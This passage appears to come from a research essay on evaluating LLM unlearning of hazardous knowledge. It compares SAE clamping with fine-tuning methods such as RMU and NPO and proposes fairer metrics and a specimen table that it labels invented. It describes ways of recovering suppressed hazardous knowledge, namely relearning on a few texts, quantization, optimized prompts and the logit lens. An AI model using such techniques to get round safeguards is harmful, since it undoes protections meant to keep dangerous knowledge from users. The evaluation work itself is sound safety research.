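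The string may instead have made a small model better at multiple choice by helping it use what it already knew or the clues in the options. Large models score between 50% and 55% on these questions from the options alone, so a score of 53.8% doesn't require transferred facts. Running the same search on a copy that hadn't memorized the test would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, a string can raise a model's score by 14 points without undoing any unlearning, so recoveries of that size by this method are poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

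For relearning, the capacity of the training texts doesn't show whether they supplied the answers. Ten samples of up to about 1,000 tokens each could carry some 150,000 bits, hundreds of times what an answer key requires, but so could almost any ten texts of that length. It is more useful to check whether the texts contain the answers, and ten articles on general biology mostly don't.

Quantization avoids the objection because it only rounds a model's weights to fewer digits and uses no text. As Ataee and Triantafillou note, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that quantization can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. Since rounding adds no facts, any answers it restores must already have been in the weights.

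### A standard for real ignorance

The experiments above measure $N_{\text{unlearned}}$, the amount of training an unlearned model needs to regain its accuracy. Measuring $N_{\text{filtered}}$ for comparison is expensive because it requires models that never had the knowledge, which have to be trained from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* that models trained on their most thoroughly filtered data substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous text. They say this was more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards that developers add after training.

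The ten retain-set samples that restored most of RMU's accuracy totaled at most about 10,000 tokens, roughly 30,000 times fewer than the filtered models were fine-tuned on. This ratio is very approximate, because the figures come from different models and data, and the research groups did not train toward the same accuracy. But the difference in training text strengthens the contrast, since the filtered models had hazardous material to learn from and the RMU-treated model had general biology. Even if the true ratio were a hundred times smaller, RMU would still be a clear case of suppression.

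NPO is a less clear case than RMU, but it probably also suppresses knowledge more than it removes it. The NPO model recovered about two thirds of its lost accuracy after ten samples and all of it after 1,000, which is at most about a million tokens. That puts it somewhat closer to removal than RMU, but still far from a model that never learned the material. In these tests, no fine-tuned model that remained generally usable and lost a substantial part of its hazard score behaved like a model trained on filtered data.

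## What a fairer comparison would measure

Comparisons of clamping with fine-tuning usually rely on a hazard score and a few measures of side effects, all taken right after unlearning. A model can score well on these even if it has lost some knowledge of harmless biology, still answers the hazardous questions in another format, or regains its accuracy after a little training. Tests for all three problems exist, but which ones matter depends on who will use the model.

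### Choosing the user first

If users can only send prompts, the evaluator should test each method as the provider would run it, with the clamp switched on or the fine-tuned weights in place. Knowledge that stays in the weights does no harm here unless a prompt can bring it out, so the test should include reworded questions and automated searches for prompts. It should also include filters such as Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, because a provider considering a clamp would want to know whether a filter works better. Łucki and colleagues had good reason to leave filters out, since they were studying what the weights contain.

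If the developer publishes the weights, the evaluator should test the weights alone. Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so this means testing the original model, which has its full accuracy before any further training. SAE methods that change the weights, such as CRISP and SSPU, can still be compared with RMU. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applied RMU and CRISP to Gemma-2-2B-it for 18 concepts, then fine-tuned the models on related paragraphs that left out the direct answers. Accuracy recovered after both methods and had leveled off by the second pass through the data, so using SAE features to guide the training evidently did not prevent recovery.

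Providers that let customers fine-tune a model need an intermediate test that keeps the clamp on throughout and reapplies RMU after the customer's training.

For every kind of user, both methods should get the same retain texts and the same number of settings to try, and the evaluator should choose the settings on different questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise, one method may look better only because the evaluator searched longer for good settings.

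### Matching the damage before comparing the forgetting

Most unlearning methods have a strength setting, and turning it up usually lowers the hazard score and the retained abilities together. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports what happened when RMU was run at increasing strength on an arithmetic task. The original model scored 86.8% on the skills to forget and 87.5% on the skills to keep. Three of the settings gave these accuracies, in percent:

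| RMU setting | Skills to forget | Skills to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 22.8 | 75.8 |
| Middle | 13.8 | 68.0 |
| Stronger | 6.8 | 61.5 |

Judged by forgetting alone, the stronger setting beats the weaker one by 16 points, even though both use the same method. Two different methods can differ by that much simply because one research group tolerated more damage.

An evaluator can avoid this by running each method $M$ at many settings $s$ and taking the lowest hazard accuracy $H_M(s)$ among those whose damage $D_M(s)$ stays within a limit $d$:

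$$F_M(d) = \min_{s\,:\,D_M(s)\,\le\,d} H_M(s)$$

Karvonen and colleagues use such a rule in SAEBench, with a single strict limit and four unrelated MMLU subjects. Reporting $F_M(d)$ at several limits, such as 1%, 3% and 5%, would show whether a method leads at only one of them. A setting should also have to pass tests for several kinds of damage at once.

For knowledge, Ataee and Triantafillou divide the test material into three parts. The forget part covers the hazardous subject, the adjacent part covers harmless knowledge from the same field, and the general part covers everything else. For each part $c$, they compute the relative accuracy drop

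$$\delta_c = 100 \times \frac{a_c^{\text{original}} - a_c^{\text{unlearned}}}{a_c^{\text{original}}}$$

where $a_c$ is the accuracy on that part. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B from 57.0% to 29.4% on the hazardous questions and from 76.25% to 55.0% on the adjacent ones, so

$$\delta_{\text{forget}} = 100 \times \frac{57.0 - 29.4}{57.0} \approx 48.4 \qquad \delta_{\text{adjacent}} = 100 \times \frac{76.25 - 55.0}{76.25} \approx 27.9$$

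The drop on general subjects was only about 1.5%, so a test without the adjacent subjects would have missed nearly all of the damage. A comparison should also report raw accuracies beside these percentages, because guessing limits how large the drops can be. Even a fall to 25% on the hazardous questions, the score expected from guessing, would count as a drop of only 56%.

Adjacent questions are hard to choose well. Ataee and Triantafillou require that none of them depend on information the method should remove, and that the original model score high enough on them for a drop to show. Zephyr-7B scores 52.5% on the adjacent biology questions, which leaves much less room for a drop than Llama's 77.5%.

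A fairer comparison would also use many of these adjacent questions. The adjacent accuracies behind the 27.9% move in steps of 2.5 points for biology and 5 for cybersecurity, which suggests sets of about 40 and 20 questions. On these sets NPO looks much gentler than RMU, with a drop of 16.4%. Ataee and Triantafillou also give results on 410 adjacent questions. If the baseline is a model that unlearning had barely changed, the same calculation on those questions gives drops of about 16% for NPO and 19% for RMU, so most of the difference disappears.

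Multiple-choice questions, however many, can miss damage to a model's ability to predict or write text. Perplexity measures the first of these. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it rises as the model finds the actual words less likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, Ataee and Triantafillou found these ratios of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before:

| Texts | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
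| Hazardous subjects | About $10^4$ | About $10^{31}$ |
| Harmless texts from the same fields | About $10^2$ | About $10^{30}$ |
| Wikipedia | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Neither method seems to do harm on Wikipedia, but both do serious damage on harmless texts from the same fields. NPO does so much that the model gives almost no probability to the words that follow, even though it had seemed to do no more damage than RMU on the adjacent questions. The comparison should therefore include text loss on both adjacent and ordinary texts.

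Fluency needs its own measure, since a model may predict other people's sentences fairly well and still write badly. Ashuach and colleagues had a language model grade the writing, which is reasonable. But they also used a harmonic mean to combine forgetting, retained accuracy, MMLU and two writing grades into one overall score. Separate columns would be better, because the combined score can rank a model that has forgotten nothing above one that has lost nearly all its above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions. This happened on Gemma-2-2B and biology, where the original model scored 54.4 overall and the RMU-treated model scored 51.9.

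A fixed set of questions can also miss losses that nobody expected. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes two ways to search for them. For RMU, the first search began with five keywords from each of 200 texts in the hazardous biology corpus, which gave 1,000 test cases on neighboring knowledge. Filtering out near-duplicates left 105. The second search used reinforcement learning to look for losses further from the subject. An evaluator comparing two methods should run such searches against both and then give each model all the questions found, because questions chosen for one model's failures would make that model look worse.

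### One table for all answer formats

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluations include a "cross-format leakage matrix", a table of how much forgotten information a model still gives in each format. In their view, a model that can still produce the information in another format has not truly unlearned it. A comparison of clamping with fine-tuning would need at least these columns:

| Format | Failure it can reveal |
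|---|---|
| Letter, with the options in several orders | A habit of choosing one letter |
| Option text | Knowledge hidden by damage to letter answers |
| Free answer | Knowledge hidden by the multiple-choice format, or broken writing |
| Added "I don't know" option | Avoidance that looks like ignorance |

Four rotations of the options are enough, rather than all 24 orders, because they put each option at each letter once. A model that always answers A then scores exactly 25%, whatever the answer key. The evaluator should also count how often the model picks the same option text in all four rotations. If it often does and is usually wrong, the method has probably replaced right answers with specific wrong ones. A model that rarely picks the same text is probably guessing or favoring one letter, and reporting the share of answers at each letter would help show which.

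The "I don't know" option needs a control, such as an irrelevant sentence. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the positions of the options, the NPO-treated model chose "I don't know" only 1.6 points more often than an irrelevant sentence, and the SimNPO-treated model chose it 0.9 points more often. This difference is better evidence than the raw rate of whether a model chooses the option for its content.

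The test's wording and scoring also matter. Across small changes to the prompt, the RMU-treated model's rate had a standard deviation of 12.1, compared with 1.1 for the original model. Gu and colleagues also report that the RMU-treated model chose "I don't know" on 8.8% of questions, whereas Reisizadeh and colleagues, who ranked the options by their wording, found 62.5% for their RMU-treated model. The models and prompts may differ, but results this far apart shouldn't appear in the same table column without a note on the scoring.

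Some formats are harder than others even for the original model, so raw accuracies are difficult to compare across columns. A filtered model makes this easier. For each format, the evaluator can compute

$$K = \frac{a_{\text{unlearned}} - a_{\text{filtered}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{filtered}}}$$

which is 1 for a model that still does as well as the original and 0 for one that does as well as a model without the knowledge. Suppose the original scores 64% by letter, the filtered model 40% and the unlearned model 30%. Then $K$ is about $-0.42$. A clearly negative value is a warning that the method has damaged something besides the knowledge, perhaps the ability to use clues in the options. The benchmark's usual ranking would reward the same result.

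Feng and colleagues would also include a memorization test, which searches for a short prompt that makes the model reproduce an answer word for word. They treat finding such a prompt as strong evidence that the model still contains the information. They treat not finding one as inconclusive, because a model can contain a fact without memorizing a particular sentence.

### Relearning as a curve

When users hold the weights, a single accuracy score after relearning doesn't show how quickly accuracy recovered. The evaluator should plot accuracy against the amount of training, starting at zero, and repeat this with texts that vary in how closely they relate to the hazardous subject, as Łucki and colleagues did. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for cases where the forget and retain material overlap, supplies relearning texts at several degrees of relatedness for four unlearning benchmarks, so different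 groups could use the same texts.

The plot also needs curves for an original model and a filtered model, both given the same fine-tuning. The original model's curve shows how much the training helps or harms a model that already has the knowledge. The filtered model's curve shows the combined effect of learning from the texts and practicing the format. If the filtered model improves as fast as the unlearned one, the test gives no evidence that the unlearned model retained the knowledge.

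*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes the second of these controls, a model trained only on the retained data. Its relearning plot shows extraction strength, which is high when a model can produce the rest of an answer from a short beginning. The control's extraction strength stayed low throughout. One altered version of NPO stayed close to the control, while RMU with ordinary weight updates rebounded sharply. This looks encouraging for NPO, but the test covers only one relearning set, a tenth of the forget set, and measures how well the model reproduces answers rather than whether it can use the facts in them.

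With both controls, the evaluator can recompute $K$ after $n$ samples, using accuracies from models all given the same training. This corrects for what the models learned from the texts, unlike a comparison with the original accuracy alone.

### What the recovery fraction adds, and how it can mislead

The recovery fraction, the share of the lost accuracy that a test brings back, needs no filtered model, so more groups can report it. For the ten retain-set samples in the test by Łucki and colleagues, with an original accuracy of 64.4%, the calculations are

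$$R_{\text{RMU}} = \frac{61.6 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} \approx 0.92 \qquad R_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{52.7 - 29.5}{64.4 - 29.5} \approx 0.66$$

$$R_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{57.0 - 27.9}{64.4 - 27.9} \approx 0.80$$

Sampling error is at most about 0.1 either way for each. Łucki and colleagues also used the logit lens, a technique that reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final ones and takes the most probable letter. It involves no training, but the same calculation works for the accuracy it brings out. The ranking of the three models depends on the measure:

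| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology accuracy, % | Refusal training, 27.9 | NPO, 29.5 | RMU, 29.9 |
| MMLU accuracy, % | RMU, 57.1 | NPO, 52.1 | Refusal training, 49.7 |
| Recovery fraction, ten samples | NPO, 0.66 | Refusal training, 0.80 | RMU, 0.92 |
| Recovery fraction, logit lens | RMU, 0.06 | NPO, 0.26 | Refusal training, 0.56 |

Someone looking only at WMDP and MMLU would choose RMU, since its hazard score is nearly as low as the others' and it did the least damage. But RMU ranks last after training on ten samples. It ranks first again under the logit lens, probably because it disrupts the activations the technique reads. Anyone who holds the weights can use whichever recovery method works best, so the evaluator should report the highest recovery found within a stated budget, along with the separate results.

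Even the ten-sample ranking isn't quite fair, because NPO lowered the model's MMLU score by six points and RMU lowered it by only one. A better test would weaken NPO until it also lowered the score by one point, then compare the curves.

If models are ranked by recovery fraction alone, a badly damaged one can rank first. The Llama model that gradient ascent wrecked, for example, recovered nothing. The evaluator should therefore exclude any model that exceeds the limits on side effects before ranking the rest by recovery.

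A method that has almost no effect causes the opposite problem. If unlearning lowers accuracy by two points and one point returns by chance, the recovery fraction is 0.5 but means very little. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology partly because cybersecurity accuracy fell less, which made those results more volatile.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports accuracy after relearning minus accuracy after unlearning, instead of a recovery fraction. This difference stays small when accuracy barely changes, but that makes an ineffective method look robust. To prevent that misreading, the paper also reports both accuracies, MMLU and text loss. A recovery fraction should be reported with the same measurements.

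### A budget for added information

Feng and colleagues propose that unlearning tests add as little new information to the model as possible. They want each evaluation to disclose an "injection budget", which includes a measure of the information the test adds and a fixed limit on it. Their experiments used two rough measures, the number of bits in the added text and how much training improved the model's performance on facts it had never seen.

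Counting bits makes some sense for an optimized prompt, whose odd tokens could contain almost anything. It works badly for ordinary texts, because the count depends on their length, not their subject. For relearning, a better budget would limit both the amount of text and how much it raises the filtered model's hazard score. For example, an evaluator might allow ten documents if they raise that score by no more than two points.

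Another way to limit the problem is to retrain on some facts and test on others, as Deeb and Roger did and as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* does. The retraining budget can then be large, because the training facts should carry almost no information about the test facts. The original model should still get the same retraining, to show how much of any gain comes from practice with the questions.

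### Objections to the design

The obvious objection is that this comparison would take too long to run. Karvonen and colleagues wanted SAEBench to finish within one to two hours per SAE, and its unlearning metric takes about 10 minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card, after 33 minutes of setup. A relearning curve with five sample sizes and three kinds of text takes 15 fine-tuning runs for every version of a model. But the runs are short, and the evaluator needs them only for versions that pass the limits on side effects. Clamping on open weights requires no fine-tuning runs.

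Measurements inside the model can take more computing time. Ataee and Triantafillou needed 10 to 15 minutes to unlearn a model but two to three hours to measure how the sensitivity of its weights changed, using three A100 GPUs. Measuring the largest model took nine to ten hours. A comparison can omit these measurements, since they don't establish whether knowledge is gone.

The lack of filtered models is harder to overcome. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, an excellent basis for the comparison. But the clamping studies used Gemma models, for which SAEs already existed or took fairly little computation to train. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* says that training SAEs and labeling their features takes so much time and computation that these methods are limited to models that already have SAEs.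 Someone would therefore have to train SAEs for the O'Brien models or train a filtered Gemma from scratch, and the first would probably take much less computation.

Until then, researchers can train a model on invented facts and use a copy that wasn't trained on them as the filtered model. This takes little compute, but Deeb and Roger's results suggest that it would make unlearning look more thorough than it is. Splitting real facts into training and test sets avoids that problem, but it doesn't show how long a model never trained on those facts would take to learn them.

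Relearning tests also have no agreed strength. Ataee and Triantafillou deliberately chose a weak one to see how easily the knowledge returns. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) keeps training until accuracy on the relearning data stops rising, which took eight passes with questions and five with documents. The choice can affect the results. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training technique meant to make unlearning survive small changes to the weights. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) found that it consistently helped RMU and NPO across several sample sizes and numbers of passes. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, however, SAM changed accuracy after relearning by only about a point for RMU and CRISP.

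*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* attributes SAM's lack of benefit to how few weights these methods change. That may be right, but the other study found a benefit for RMU too. The two studies also used different data, and this one trained until recovery had leveled off. A full recovery curve would show whether SAM prevents recovery or only delays it, without requiring agreement on one correct strength.

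### A specimen table

The table below shows what a complete result might look like. **Every method and number in it is invented.** C is a clamp, F is ordinary fine-tuning, S is fine-tuning guided by SAE features, and W is a method that wrecks the model. Accuracies and letter shares are in percent. Relearning uses harmless biology texts.

| Measure | Original | Filtered | C | F | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
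| **Protections on** | | | | | | |
| General accuracy | 60 | 60 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 27 |
| Adjacent accuracy | 70 | 68 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 28 |
| Loss added on ordinary text | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 6.1 |
| Loss added on adjacent text | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 |
| Fluency, out of 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Hazard accuracy, letter, four orders | 64 | 40 | 29 | 30 | 41 | 25 |
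| Hazard accuracy, option text | 46 | 28 | 28 | 37 | 29 | 25 |
| Hazard accuracy, free answer | 38 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Share of answers at A / B / C / D | 26/25/25/24 | 27/25/24/24 | 55/17/15/13 | 44/21/18/17 | 28/25/24/23 | 98/1/1/0 |
| "I don't know" minus irrelevant option, points | 4 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| **Weights alone** | | | | | | |
| Hazard accuracy, no relearning | 64 | 40 | 64 | 30 | 41 | 25 |
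| Hazard accuracy, 10 texts | 64 | 41 | 64 | 58 | 43 | 25 |
| Hazard accuracy, 1,000 texts | 65 | 44 | 65 | 64 | 51 | 26 |
| Recovery fraction, 10 texts | – | – | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| $K$, 1,000 texts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.33 | −0.86 |

The first rows to read in the table are those on side effects. C, F and S did the same amount of damage, so comparing their forgetting is fair. W is excluded from this comparison, although it has the lowest hazard score and recovery fraction. Its strongly negative $K$ confirms that it does far worse than a model that merely lacks the knowledge.

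Most leaderboards rank by letter accuracy, which would put C and F ahead of S. But the filtered model scores 40%, so S's 41% is about what a model without the knowledge should score. C and F score well below that and favor the letter A, which suggests that they have disrupted the model's ability to take the test.

C and S both look good when users only send prompts. In the other two formats, C scores no higher than the filtered model, and S scores only one point higher. F scores much higher, at 37% by option text and 15% in free answers. A provider would still want to test C and S with reworded questions and prompt searches before relying on either.

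With the weights alone, C offers no protection. Its recovery fraction of 1.00 compares its accuracy with the clamp on and off, so the ten texts did not contribute to it. F loses its protection after ten texts. S resists recovery much better, but after a thousand texts it has moved a third of the way from the filtered model to the original, so some of the knowledge had probably survived. S is the only one of the three usable methods that comes close to removing the knowledge, and nobody has yet published results like these for a real SAE method.
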